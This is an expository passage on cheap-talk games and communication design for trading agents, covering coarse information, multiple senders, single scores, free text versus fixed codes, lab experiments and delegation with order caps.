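Full knowledge does so much harm because the sender's incentive to misreport varies within a cell. Suppliers near the top want to move up even if the average supplier in the cell would lose by it, so each equilibrium cell has to be 4b longer than the one below it. An agent that can't tell where it is in the cell has only the average incentive, so the cells can be equal and more numerous. At b = 1/4, where ordinary cheap talk conveys nothing, two equal cells still support truthful reports and reduce the loss from 0.0833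 to 0.0208.

The fourth row of the table matters because of an earlier result by Dessein, who found that when preferences are not too far apart, a principal does better to let a perfectly informed expert decide than to ask for advice. Ivanov shows that limiting the expert's information reverses this ranking. In the running example, the reversal holds for every bias up to 1/4 because the loss from equal cells is below b².

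More cells don't always help. At b = 0.08, seven cells are possible only if narrow cells of length 0.04 alternate with wide ones of length 0.28, and the loss rises to 0.0055. Equal cells also suit only uniformly distributed states and squared-error losses. In *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2024), a designer with a limited number of signals uses narrower cells where states are more likely and where a better decision is worth more. Later work by Kreutzkamp and by Lou, cited in that paper, shows that the best arrangement under cheap talk may not consist of simple ranges, because one range of states may lead to either of two signals.

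*Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives an example in which the sender gains from knowing less. A seller has an artwork that is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or an obvious fake. The buyer gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 on either fake. The seller gains 1 from selling an original or a good fake, but loses 5 in reputation from selling an obvious fake. A seller that can tell all three apart would pass off good fakes as originals. Buying would then lose the buyer 2 on average, so it never buys, and both get nothing.

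If the seller knows only whether the piece is a fake, it would lose 2 on average by selling a fake, so it reports fakes honestly. The buyer then buys originals, and each gains 1/3 on average. Arieli and colleagues prove that when the receiver has only two actions, any filter on the sender's information that helps the sender does not hurt the receiver. They also give a fast algorithm that finds the best filter in such games.

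The difficulty is keeping the sender from learning the exact state. If the supplier's agent in the six-cell arrangement could secretly look up the exact capacity, it would misreport in 40% of states, because it would report the next cell up whenever capacity was within 0.08 below one of the five boundaries. Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, compare a sender that publicly commits to a way of investigating the state with one that knows the state from the start. The informed sender's reports have to be credible even though it could act on finer information, and this extra constraint can make its best equilibrium worse for it than the committed sender's.

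The restriction is at least feasible with software, because an operator can set which records an agent may query. The supplier also has a reason to agree to it beforehand, since its average loss falls from 0.0327 to 0.0087.

A sender can also remain partly ignorant without a designer if information is expensive. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies a sender that pays for its information before giving advice, and proves that in every equilibrium the sender passes on everything it has learned, because paying for a detail only to conceal it would be a waste. With a uniform state and squared errors, a sender with an upward bias can be more precise when it recommends larger actions, whereas in Crawford and Sobel's equilibria higher reports are less precise. An agent that has to spend money or computing time on each query might therefore report more faithfully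 than one with free access to everything.

### Asking each sender a different question

A buyer often needs to know several things and can ask more than one agent. In 2002 the economist Marco Battaglini showed that a receiver can get two biased senders to reveal all of a state with several dimensions when both senders know it. The receiver asks each sender a question chosen so that, if the other sender answers honestly, the sender can move the receiver's action only in a direction in which that sender has no bias.

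For instance, suppose a buyer orders two goods, with spare capacities ω₁ and ω₂. The factory's agent wants the order for the first good to be b too high and has no bias on the second. A distributor's agent, equally well informed, wants both orders to be b too high. The buyer asks the factory's agent only for the total, ω₁ + ω₂, and the distributor's agent only for ω₁. It then orders the distributor's figure for the first good, and the factory's total minus that figure for the second.

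If the factory overstates the total by s, the order for the first good doesn't change, and the order for the second is s too high. The factory's loss is b² + s², so it does best with s = 0. If the distributor overstates ω₁ by s, the first order rises by s and the second falls by s. Its loss is (s − b)² + (s + b)², which equals 2s² + 2b² and is also smallest at s = 0. Both agents tell the truth however large b is, and the buyer learns both capacities exactly. If the buyer had asked the factory about the first good, the factory would have exaggerated.

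Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested the idea in a laboratory with 492 students at National Taiwan University. The state combined left or right with up or down, and all four combinations were equally likely. Two senders saw the state and each sent the receiver a recommendation. The receiver then chose one of four actions. An action that matched the state earned the receiver 50 points and each sender 20. In the state "left, up", for example, the first sender would have earned 50 points if the receiver had chosen "left, down", and the second if the receiver had chosen "right, up".

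Suppose the receiver relies on the first sender for left or right and on the second for up or down. If the second sender truthfully says "up", the first gets 20 points from "left, up" and nothing from "right, up", so it reports "left". The second sender faces the same choice on its own dimension.

Lai and colleagues ran eight versions of the game, with four 50-round sessions of each. The table shows how often the receiver took the right action in the last 30 rounds. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. "Aligned" means that, in every state, each sender's favorite action matches the receiver's on the dimension assigned to that sender. In the "diagonal" games, the first sender had to reveal which diagonal of the two-by-two grid the state lay on.

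| Game | Messages per sender | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| One sender | 4 | 39% |
| Two senders | 4 | 48% |
| One sender, aligned | 4 | 45% |
| Two senders, aligned | 4 | 73% |
| Two senders | 2 | 84% |
| Two senders, diagonal | 4 | 46% |
| Two senders, diagonal | 2 | 84% |

A second sender helped, but restricting the messages helped more. With a menu of four messages, each sender could recommend a complete action, while with two it could address only its own dimension. Full revelation is an equilibrium under either format, so equilibrium theory doesn't predict the increase from 48% with four messages to 84% with two. The shorter menu seems to have affected which equilibrium people reached, much as in Milgrom's argument, although here the receiver could respond however it liked. Each comparison uses only eight sessions, but all four sessions with the shorter menu did better than all four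 with the longer one.

The longer menu did harm because receivers often faced contradictory recommendations and had no settled way to resolve them. In the state "left, down", for example, the first sender's favorite action was "right, up", worth 60 points. With four messages, first senders recommended it 47% of the time and the true state only 26%. When the first sender said "right, up" and the second said "left, down", receivers chose "right, up" a third of the time, which rewarded the lie. With two messages, no pair of answers could conflict. Receivers followed the combined advice at least 91% of the time, and senders had little to gain by lying.

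In a further version, Lai and colleagues kept the two-message menu but removed the state "right, down", so the answers "right" and "down" together described an impossible state. To deter lying, receivers would have had to respond to that pair with "left, up" at least 80% of the time. They did so 21% of the time, and mostly chose one of the two actions that a lying sender might have wanted. Honest reports of "left" by first senders in the state "left, down" fell from 89% to 40%, and receivers took the correct action in 67% of rounds. When a form splits a question between agents, the designer should check that every combination of answers describes a possible state, or decide in advance how the receiver will respond to those that don't.

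The experiment also tested this view under favorable conditions. Given the payoffs, there was a question each sender could benefit from answering honestly, and the short menu was limited to answers to that question. In a separate experiment by Vespa and Wilson with a much larger set of states, which Lai and colleagues discuss, senders exaggerated and usually revealed only part of what they knew.

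Arieli and colleagues note that with three or more equally informed senders, the receiver can instead simply ask all of them for the state and believe the majority. If the others are honest, one sender's lie doesn't change the majority, so honesty is an equilibrium. The equilibrium is weak because a sender who lies alone loses nothing, and two suppliers out of three could collude.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when several AI advisers with different interests can serve a user as well as a single adviser that shares the user's interests would. They assume that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs matches the user's payoff to within ε, apart from a constant. In their example, a doctor consults medical models sponsored by rival drug companies. Each model favors its sponsor's drug, but the biases cancel out on average.

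In the running example, two suppliers' agents with biases of +b and −b meet the condition exactly. If x is the difference between the order and the true capacity, their losses average to x² + b², which is the buyer's loss plus a constant. If every agent the buyer can ask wants larger orders, no weighting of their losses removes the bias.

Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the user's payoff is then within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide. They suppose that one adviser switches to the rule a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The argument requires that the user end up with the same outcome whichever adviser switches, which holds if a single adviser can tell the user enough to identify the best action. In equilibrium no adviser gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs doesn't rise. That average tracks the user's payoff, so the user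 can't gain much from the switch either and must already be doing nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser.

This result differs from the case for coarse formats in two of its assumptions. First, the advisers commit to their conversation rules before the user responds, as when a company deploys a model with fixed weights, so this isn't cheap talk. Second, the messages must be rich enough to carry everything the user needs, and a form with two labels couldn't do that.

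Collina and colleagues also tested whether averaging works. In the first test, a language model with a hand-written prompt stood in for the user and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, while up to 100 rewordings of that prompt served as advisers. The best weighted mixture of advisers came substantially closer to the user's judgments than any single adviser. The same happened with film ratings and with people's answers to opinion surveys. The first test is an easy one for averaging, because rewordings of one prompt scatter around the original, unlike suppliers that all profit from larger orders.

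### One score for many dimensions

A format can also be coarse because it combines several facts in a single number. A marketplace might ask each supplier's agent for one readiness score that covers both capacity and quality. Even with unlimited decimal places, that score would still combine the two facts. *Simple Communication* (Bizzotto and Hancart, 2025) shows that combining facts this way creates a reason to misreport even when the two agents have identical payoffs.

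Let x and y be capacity and quality, standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, and jointly normal with correlation 0.5. The buyer makes one decision about each, and both agents have the same loss, the sum of the two squared errors. Suppose the marketplace defines the score as x. A buyer's agent that reads a score s takes x to be s and, because of the correlation, expects y to be s/2.

If a supplier with x = 1 and y = 0 honestly reports a score of 1, the decisions are 1 and 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. If it reports 0.8, the decisions are 0.8 and 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.20. The buyer gains as much as the supplier, so the supplier isn't exploiting it. But the supplier is using one number to correct two decisions, so its score no longer represents x, and a buyer's agent that learns this will change its response.

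Only some scores survive this process. With these numbers, the sum x + y and the difference x − y both do. If the supplier reports a sum of s, the buyer's agent sets each decision to s/2, and the supplier can do no better than report the true sum. The total loss is 0.5 with the sum and 1.5 with the difference, compared with 2 for no communication. Bizzotto and Hancart prove that with squared-error losses, every equilibrium score is either linear in the state or a coarser version of a linear score. For normally distributed states, the linear equilibrium scores are the best and the worst of all linear scores. They also show that the agents would do better if the sender could commit to a scoring rule in advance.

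*Communicating about Endogenous Issues* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2026) extends the problem to agents that agree on the ideal decision but disagree about which errors matter most. In its example, a manager advises a firm's owner on the budgets of two products, and the owner has time for only one figure. The owner cares mainly about the first product, while the manager cares most about the total. If the owner asks for the first product's ideal budget, the manager will inflate it whenever the second product needs more money. The manager can honestly report either the total or the difference between the two budgets, because she cares about the total and the difference separately.

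Under Lipnowski and Ravid's assumptions, the sender's priorities and the distribution of states determine which figures the sender can report truthfully. The receiver's priorities do not affect this. Suppose the two ideal budgets are independent and equally variable, and the owner puts weights of 98 and 2 on the two products. Hearing either the total or the difference is then worth 50 to the owner, out of a possible 100. A manager who divided the problem by product, as the owner does, could report on the first product, which is worth 98 to the owner, but might equally report on the second, which is worth 2.

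## The view that open language conveys more than fixed codes

Every closed format rules out some statements, and its designer may not know which ones the agents will need. The case for open language is that two agents who share a language can make statements that neither has made before, and that the receiver sometimes has good reason to believe them.

### New statements that are worth believing

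*Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (Farrell, 1993) used this idea to rule out some equilibria, including many babbling ones. Farrell used the term "neologism" for an unused message with a clear literal meaning. A neologism is credible if the senders it describes are exactly the ones who would gain from being believed. Farrell argued that if an equilibrium allows a credible neologism, some sender will use it and the equilibrium will break down.

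Suppose b = 0.04 and the buyer's agent has been ordering 0.5 regardless of the message it receives. A supplier's agent now writes, "Our capacity is below 0.28." If the buyer's agent believes this, it orders 0.14. A supplier prefers an order of 0.14 to one of 0.5 when its ideal order is below their midpoint, 0.32, which means its capacity is below 0.28. So exactly the suppliers with capacity below 0.28 want to send this message. The buyer's agent can work this out, so it has a reason to believe the message.

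For other biases the cutoff t solves t + b = (t/2 + 1/2)/2, which gives

t = (1 − 4b)/3.

A statement of this kind exists whenever b is below 1/4. Once suppliers start using it, the buyer's agent raises its order for everyone else, and a few more suppliers switch to the modest claim. At b = 0.04, the cutoff rises from 0.28 to 0.42, the boundary of the two-cell equilibrium, and the buyer's agent's loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0224.

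A form with two labels split at 0.5 doesn't make this possible. If the buyer's agent believed "low", it would order 0.25, but suppliers with capacities between 0.335 and 0.5 would rather keep the order of 0.5. "Low" fails Farrell's test because it describes these suppliers but they don't want to use it. "High" fails too, because suppliers between 0.5 and 0.585 don't want the order of 0.75. A designer who knew b could write a better label. With free text, the agents can find the right sentence themselves, although the buyer's agent still has to know b to see that it is credible.

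One reply, the synonym argument, is that agents could babble by using every sentence in the language at random, leaving no sentence unused. Farrell found this implausible. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, point out that it won't happen if senders even slightly prefer short and simple messages.

Gordon and colleagues, whose selection result depends on a shared ordering of messages, also rely on unused messages to rule out babbling. If everyone reads messages as running from low to high, the buyer's agent can only take an unused message at the bottom to mean a capacity of zero, and would order zero. A supplier with nothing to sell prefers that to the babbling order of 1/2 when b is below 1/4. But this argument needs only as many messages as the best equilibrium has cells, which is four at b = 0.04. With a longer list, only the highest messages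 stay in use, so suppliers filling in a number field with two decimal places would end up writing only 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 or 1.00. The result supports a vocabulary that is large enough and clearly ordered, which need not be free text.

Farrell's test also has a serious flaw, which he acknowledged: in some games no equilibrium passes it. Gordon and colleagues note that this is typically true of the game used as the running example here. In the four-cell equilibrium at b = 0.04, suppliers with capacities above 0.51 get an order of 0.755. The statement "our capacity is above 0.783" is credible under the test, because the resulting order of 0.892 appeals to exactly the suppliers it describes. But when those suppliers leave the top cell, the average capacity of the rest drops to 0.647. The buyer's agent cuts its order to match, and then every supplier above 0.729 prefers to claim "above 0.783".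 A new sentence can therefore get two agents out of babbling, but can't keep calibrated agents above the limit that their bias sets.

### When the new statement is "I won't tell you"

A credible new statement can also reduce what the receiver learns. Lai and Lim tested this with students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The sender saw whether a number was above 50. The receiver then chose among three actions: one suited to high numbers, one to low numbers, and a safe one that was best for a receiver who knew nothing.

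In one game, a sender of either type earned 20 points if the receiver identified its type and 30 if the receiver played safe. The statement "I won't tell you" was therefore credible, since both types wanted the receiver to believe it. In the other game, playing safe gave the high type 50 points and the low type only 10, so the statement was not credible because only the high type wanted the receiver to believe it. Forty students played each version for 20 rounds. The table shows how often the sender told the truth about its type and the receiver responded with the matching action.

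| Who gains from "I won't tell you" | Without that message | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Both types | 66% | 21% |
| High type only | 55% | 39% |

The fall from 66% to 21% is statistically significant, but the fall from 55% to 39% is not. Senders in the second game used the extra message more than theory predicts, in 58% of high cases and 31% of low ones. But receivers often worked out the truth anyway. Counting every correct action, whatever the message, raises the second game's rate with three messages to 51%.

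A sender writing free text can always say that it won't answer. A fixed code can remove that option, which helps the receiver when every type of sender would prefer to withhold information.

Lai and Lim also ran sessions in which the messages were symbols, such as $ and %, that had no meaning at the start. Most groups came to use the two symbols for different types within 20 rounds, but behavior varied more between groups than it did with English sentences. Agents that have to invent a code may not get the benefits of a shared language straight away.

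### People reveal more than equilibrium predicts

The main experimental evidence for open language starts from a finding that economists call overcommunication. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) had people play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with five states and five matching messages. Less information got through when the players' interests were further apart, as the theory predicts, and average payoffs were close to those of the most informative equilibrium. But the senders' messages were consistently more informative than the theory allows.

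One possible explanation is the message format. Equilibrium requires vague statements, such as "somewhere above 0.3", which are awkward to make when the only messages are exact numbers. Senders might instead add something to the true number, which the receiver can partly undo. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this explanation with 74 people in Pittsburgh. The sender saw a whole number from −100 to 100, and the receiver had to guess it. Senders wanted the guess to be 80 too high in the first 15 rounds and 40 too high in the next 15. These biases equal 0.4 and 0.2 on the running example's scale. In three of the six sessions, senders chose a number with a slider, and in the other three they typed whatever they liked.

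Play was further from equilibrium with free text than with the slider, the opposite of what Minozzi and Woon expected. The correlation between the true number and the guess was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with the slider. Guesses missed by an average of 39.0 with text and 43.6 with the slider, while the most informative equilibria would give an average miss of about 45.5 over the two halves.

People rarely used their new freedom to be vague in the way the theory suggests. Only 4% of the typed messages gave a range, while 72% gave a precise number or recommendation, 13% used loose wording such as "a medium positive number", and 11% said nothing relevant. But the precise numbers were more accurate than those from the slider. The next table shows how much the number in the message rose, on average, for each one-point rise in the true number. A perfectly honest sender would score 1.

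| Sender's bias | Slider | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 80 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

The comparison is not quite fair, because senders in the text sessions could choose not to give a number. That choice may be part of the explanation, since a number is more informative when the sender could have withheld it.

Most of the gains went to senders. At the larger bias, text raised a sender's expected pay by $1.16 and a receiver's by a statistically insignificant $0.14. The share of guesses between the two players' ideals rose by 17 percentage points, so text prevented some guesses that were bad for both. At the smaller bias, each side gained a little under $0.40, and neither gain was significant. With only three sessions per format, the experiment is stronger evidence that free text does not harm receivers than that it helps them.

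*Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (Wood, 2022) tests one feature of open language experimentally, the option of being imprecise. 42 students at Clemson University sent messages about a state from 1 to 5, and the sender wanted the action to be 2 higher than the state. If players were rational and self-interested, no message would carry any information. Senders in the base version could name only a single number, while those in the richer version could also say "1, 2 or 3", "2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4 or 5".

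The three vague options made the precise messages more accurate. When senders could only be precise, 51% of messages were "5", and the average state behind a "4" was just 2.53. With the vague options, "5" fell to 34% of messages, and the average state behind a "4" rose to 3.36. Vague messages made up 45% of the total, and 57% of them were true. In the base version, by contrast, senders told the truth only 15% of the time when the state was below 5. (The richer version's figures include some rounds in which the sender itself saw only a range, but people behaved much the same in those.)

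The average gap between message and state fell from 1.52 to 1.22, and the gap between message and action fell from 1.30 to 0.98. The second drop means that receivers trusted the messages more, but not necessarily that their loss was lower. In both versions, they still chose actions that were too high on average. Wood also describes an experiment by Deversi and colleagues in which senders could not lie at all. Vague options reduced the information conveyed in that experiment, because senders used them to exploit naive receivers. Vagueness therefore seems to help when it replaces lies but hurt when it replaces the truth.

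### Dislike of lying or limited reasoning

Overcommunication has two main explanations. One is that people dislike lying and will give up some money to avoid it. The other is that they reason only a few steps ahead. In this account, the simplest senders tell the truth and the simplest receivers believe it. More sophisticated players respond to the behavior of less sophisticated ones, and nobody reasons all the way to equilibrium.

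Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, compared the explanations in a game where the state is blue or green and the sender can say "blue", "green" or "either". The table shows the points for each of the receiver's three actions.

| Receiver's action | Points if the state is blue | Points if the state is green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 for each player | 30 for the sender, 10 for the receiver |
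| Y | 10 for each player | 10 for the sender, 80 for the receiver |
| Z | 50 for each player | 50 for each player |

In every equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing and chooses Z. But suppose a selfish sender expects the receiver to take messages literally. In the blue state it says "blue" and gets 80. In the green state it says "either", which brings it 50, because "blue" would bring only 30 and "green" only 10. This sender never lies, although it has no objection to lying, and a receiver who understands it can always tell the two states apart.

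Now suppose the format drops "either". The same short-sighted sender says "blue" in both states, because 30 points is better than 10, and its messages stop carrying information. A sender that would give up more than 20 points to avoid a lie says "green" in the green state, so its messages fully reveal the state. Removing the vague option therefore makes a sender reveal the state only if it dislikes lying that strongly, and a sender with a weaker dislike lies.

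Lafky and colleagues had players work in pairs and explain their suggestions to a partner, which showed what each player believed about the other side. The vast majority of truthful messages were best responses to those beliefs. Honesty in a separate task, where people reported to the experimenter and no other player was involved, poorly predicted honesty in the game. Concern for the other player's earnings also had hardly any effect. These results favor limited reasoning as the explanation for truthful messages.

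Limited reasoning also predicts that people will play closer to equilibrium in a simpler game, since they have less to work out. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had Taiwanese subjects play a five-state game and a three-state version, and found behavior closer to equilibrium in the smaller game. But the smaller game had fewer states as well as fewer messages, so the result can't be attributed to the vocabulary alone.

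Minozzi and Woon draw the same conclusion from their own data. They argue that a dislike of lying is a fixed disposition that should have the same effect in any medium, but that behavior differed between the slider and free text. This inference seems hasty because free text lets a reluctant liar be evasive instead, so a fixed dislike of false statements would also produce different behavior in the two formats.

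Wood's estimates are consistent with both explanations. About 27% of the subjects appeared to dislike lying at least moderately. Subjects also reasoned almost one step less when they had the vague options, probably because the game was harder to think through. This shallower reasoning accounted for most of the increase in receivers' trust. The longer menu itself had the largest effect on senders, since even selfish senders often chose a vague message when the state was low.

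All of this evidence comes from people, mostly students playing for small sums. An AI agent might have no dislike of lying, and it might reason more or fewer steps ahead than a student does. Only tests on language models can show whether they also reveal more than equilibrium predicts. If they don't, much of the experimental case for open language would not apply to them, leaving Farrell's argument about escaping from babbling.

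### When agents do not share a vocabulary

Farrell assumed that both sides know what every sentence means. Blume and Board (2009), in *Language Barriers*, drop that assumption and study a receiver who doesn't know which messages the sender can use.

In the simplest example, the two sides have identical interests, so b = 0. Every supplier can send a default message, but only half of them also have a message for "high", as could happen if some agents run an older version of a protocol. Suppliers with both messages use "high" when their capacity is above 0.618. When the buyer's agent reads the default message, it can't tell whether the supplier has little capacity or lacks the "high" message, so it compromises with an order of 0.427. On average, that is too large for suppliers who chose the default, whose average capacity is 0.309, and too small for those who had no other message, whose average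 is 0.5. The receiver's loss is 0.0608, compared with 0.0521 if the buyer's agent knew which messages each supplier had.

Blume and Board prove that every best equilibrium between agents with common interests involves some distortion of this kind, if every possible vocabulary has some chance of occurring. A published list of codes with definitions largely avoids the problem, but open language is especially prone to it, because two agents trained on different data may attach different meanings to the same phrase or not know each other's technical terms.

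When interests conflict, the same uncertainty can help because, like the channel errors described earlier, it leads the buyer's agent to answer the default message with a larger order. Blume and Board show that, with the right distribution of vocabularies, the receiver's loss can fall to b(1 − b)/3, the lowest level a neutral mediator could achieve. At b = 1/4, where agents with a fully shared language convey nothing, the loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0625. At b = 0.04 it falls only from 0.0132 to 0.0128, which hardly justifies the misunderstandings.

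## The view that designers should restrict the response, not the report

A supplier's agent exaggerates because the buyer's agent orders more when the report is higher. Most of the proposals so far change what the supplier's agent may say or know, and leave the buyer's agent free to respond. Under delegation, the supplier's agent may say anything, but the buyer's agent commits in advance to a set of permitted orders, and the report determines which one it places.

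### A cap on the order

The economist Bengt Holmström started this line of work in 1977. According to Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational Delegation* (2004), he saw that letting an informed agent choose from a set of decisions is equivalent to asking it for information and promising to act on the answer in a particular way. Holmström proved that a best set exists but did not describe it, which Melumad and Shibano did in 1991 for a uniformly distributed state.

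In the running example, the best set is every order up to a cap. Call the cap c. A supplier whose ideal order, ω + b, is below the cap takes that order, and the buyer loses b². Every supplier with capacity above c − b orders exactly c, and the buyer loses (c − ω)². Averaging over all capacities gives

receiver's loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

Raising the cap slightly changes this loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is negative for low caps and positive for high ones, and it is zero at

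c = 1 − b.

The cap then binds for suppliers with capacities above 1 − 2b. Their average capacity is 1 − b, so the cap is also the order that the buyer would choose if it knew only that the supplier had hit the cap. Substituting it into the loss gives

receiver's loss = b² − 4b³/3.

At b = 0.08, the cap is 0.92 and the loss is 0.0057, about a fifth of the loss in the best cheap-talk equilibrium. The supplier also gains. Its average loss is 8b³/3, or 0.0014, because it gets its ideal order unless that order exceeds the cap.

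| Bias b | Loss with best cheap talk | Loss if the supplier orders freely | Best cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | 0.96 | 0.0015 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 | 0.92 | 0.0057 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.88 | 0.0121 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.75 | 0.0417 |
| 0.40 | 0.0833 | 0.1600 | 0.60 | 0.0747 |

For small biases, nearly all of the improvement comes from letting the supplier decide, and the cap adds little. At b = 0.4, letting the supplier decide without a cap would be worse for the buyer than ignoring the supplier, but with the cap it is still slightly better. At b = 1/2, the cap falls to 1/2, every supplier chooses the cap, and the report no longer has any effect.

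Holmström's equivalence turns the cap into a reporting rule. The supplier reports its capacity as r, and the protocol orders the smaller of r + b and 1 − b. With b = 0.08, a supplier with capacity 0.4 reports 0.4 and gets its ideal order of 0.48. A supplier with capacity 0.9 would like 0.98, but no report can produce an order above 0.92, so it can do no better than report 0.9. The rule still uses the report, and it is incentive-compatible because it already adds the amount by which the supplier would otherwise want to exaggerate.

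If the designer misjudges the bias, reports stop being truthful, but the receiver loses very little accuracy. Suppose the rule assumes a bias of 0.08 and the true bias is 0.12. Suppliers whose ideal orders are below the cap still get them by adding 0.04 to their reports. Most reports are then false, but the receiver's loss is 0.0123, compared with 0.0121 under the correct rule.

### Gaps, lotteries and missing priors

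Besides capping orders, the buyer could forbid some orders below the cap, so that a supplier wanting a little more has to ask for a lot more. In the running example, this only does harm. If the buyer forbids a range of orders of width d, half of the affected suppliers move down to its lower end and half move up to its upper end. The average order stays the same, but the errors spread out, which adds d³/12 to the loss.

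The result can differ if capacities are not uniformly distributed. If more of the affected suppliers are in the lower half of the gap, the gap lowers the average order and offsets some of the bias. For a narrow gap, this benefit exceeds the harm only where the density of capacities falls at a proportional rate above 1/b. At b = 0.08, that is a fall of about 12% for every 0.01 of capacity, which would be unusual. This is consistent with *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), which shows more generally that an unbroken interval of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

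Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that the plain cap is still the best rule in the running example even if the buyer can randomize its orders. Attaching a lottery to high reports would discourage exaggeration, because it makes larger orders less predictable and a supplier with a squared-error loss dislikes risk. But the extra variance raises the buyer's expected loss by exactly as much as the supplier's, and the better incentives never make up for it.

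Randomness can help a receiver that doesn't know how likely each state is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds the rule that minimizes worst-case regret, where regret is how far the receiver falls short of what it could have achieved. The best rule offers a fixed default action and sometimes also an interval of higher actions whose limits are drawn at random. The default is b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)), and actions in a gap just above it are unavailable. At b = 0.3, the default is about 0.285 and the gap runs to about 0.315. Without the gap, a supplier with no capacity would choose its own ideal of 0.3 instead of the default.

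### Two actions instead of a continuum

Restricting the response can also make cheap talk informative where it otherwise could not be. If b = 0.3, which is above the 1/4 limit, and the buyer can order only 0 or the maximum, 1, a supplier prefers 1 when its ideal order is above 1/2, which means its capacity is above 0.2. Suppliers with capacity above 0.2 can then say "high" and the rest "low". After "high", the average capacity is 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0, so the buyer orders 1. After "low", it is 0.1, so the buyer orders 0. Neither side gains by deviating, and the buyer's agent doesn't need to commit to anything.

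If the buyer could place any order, the split would drift down as it did with the two labels earlier, and after the buyer adjusted its orders twice, every supplier would say "high". The two-action limit prevents this by stopping the buyer from making those adjustments.

But the buyer is worse off with this informative talk than with no talk and a free choice of order. Its loss is 0.2³/3 + 0.8³/3, or about 0.173, compared with 0.083 when it hears nothing and orders 1/2. It learns whether capacity is above 0.2 but can't make good use of that information.

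| Orders available at b = 0.3 | What the buyer learns | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Nothing | 0.333 |
| 0 or 1 | Whether capacity is above 0.2 | 0.173 |
| 0 or 1 | Exact capacity | 0.083 |
| Any | Nothing | 0.083 |
| 0.34 or 0.66 | Whether capacity is above 0.2 | 0.058 |
| Any up to 0.7, chosen by the supplier | Capacity, if below 0.4 | 0.054 |

If the buyer could order only 0 or 1, its loss even with perfect information would be no lower than if it could order 1/2 and ignored the messages. Ranking these arrangements by how much the messages reveal would therefore put them in the wrong order.

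The row with orders of 0.34 and 0.66 has the same messages and the same split at 0.2 as the row with orders of 0 and 1, but a third of the loss. The split depends only on the midpoint between the two orders, which is 1/2 in both rows, so a designer can move both orders equally toward it without changing what suppliers say. The buyer's agent needs no promise to choose the intended orders, because 0.66 is the closer one to the 0.6 it would like to order after "high", and 0.34 is the closer one to the 0.1 it would like after "low". These are the best two orders at this bias, and they do almost as well as the cap.

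### Decoding only some messages

A receiver can also commit to a way of reading messages. *Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (Vora and Kulkarni, 2023) studies a sender that observes a long sequence of random symbols and reports on all of them at once. The receiver first announces how it will decode every possible message. The sender then picks the message that gives it the highest average payoff and sends it over an error-free channel.

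Suppose a supplier has spare capacity on 20% of days and is full on the rest. It gains 1 for each full day that the buyer's agent believes is spare, and loses 2 for each spare day that the agent believes is full. If the agent takes every report at face value, the supplier claims that every day is spare. Now suppose the agent accepts a ten-day report only if it lists exactly two spare days, and otherwise replaces it with an arbitrary sequence that has two. A supplier with two spare days can then make the agent believe a full day is spare only if the agent also believes a spare day is full. This would leave the supplier with a net loss of 1, so it tells the truth.

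A supplier that has one or three spare days can't report accurately under this rule. But over a long period, the actual share will almost always be close to 20%, so the supplier needs to misreport only a small fraction of days. Vora and Kulkarni prove that with two symbols, the receiver can drive the probability of more than a small fraction of errors to zero exactly when the payoffs from the two lies add up to less than zero. Here they add up to −1. If the sum is zero or more, that probability goes to one whatever rule the receiver announces.

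Accepting more reports can ruin the scheme. If the buyer's agent also accepts reports with three spare days, a supplier with two reports three and gains 1. In Vora and Kulkarni's numerical example, the lies have the same payoffs but the favored symbol occurs 30% of the time. Each enlargement of the accepted set lowers the probability of correct recovery, although it would help if the sender were cooperative.

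Vora and Kulkarni express the limit as a rate, in bits per symbol, that counts the sequences the receiver decodes correctly. With 20% spare days, the rate has to be at least 0.72 bits per day, the entropy of the source, and can't exceed 0.97, although the channel could carry a full bit. A supplier that claims at least 40% spare days can't lose anything, even if every claim is false, because it gains at least 0.4 per day on average from the false claims and loses at most 2 × 0.2 from the real spare days. Any rule with a rate above 0.97 has to accept some of these false reports, and its error probability goes to one.

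The method also works for some senders that gain from many of the possible lies. In an example with three symbols, the sender gains 1 from any of three lies and loses 4 from any of the other three, and the receiver can still recover the sequence almost perfectly. But the buyer's agent needs a lot of information. It has to know the long-run frequency of each symbol and enough about the supplier's payoffs to be sure that swapping true claims for false ones loses the supplier money.

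### Software agents that divide up work

In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein asked which rules would make honesty advantageous for software agents from rival companies. They imagined that the companies' engineers would agree on a negotiation protocol, after which each could program a deceptive agent. *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation* announced the main results, and *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains* (1996) gave the full theory with proofs.

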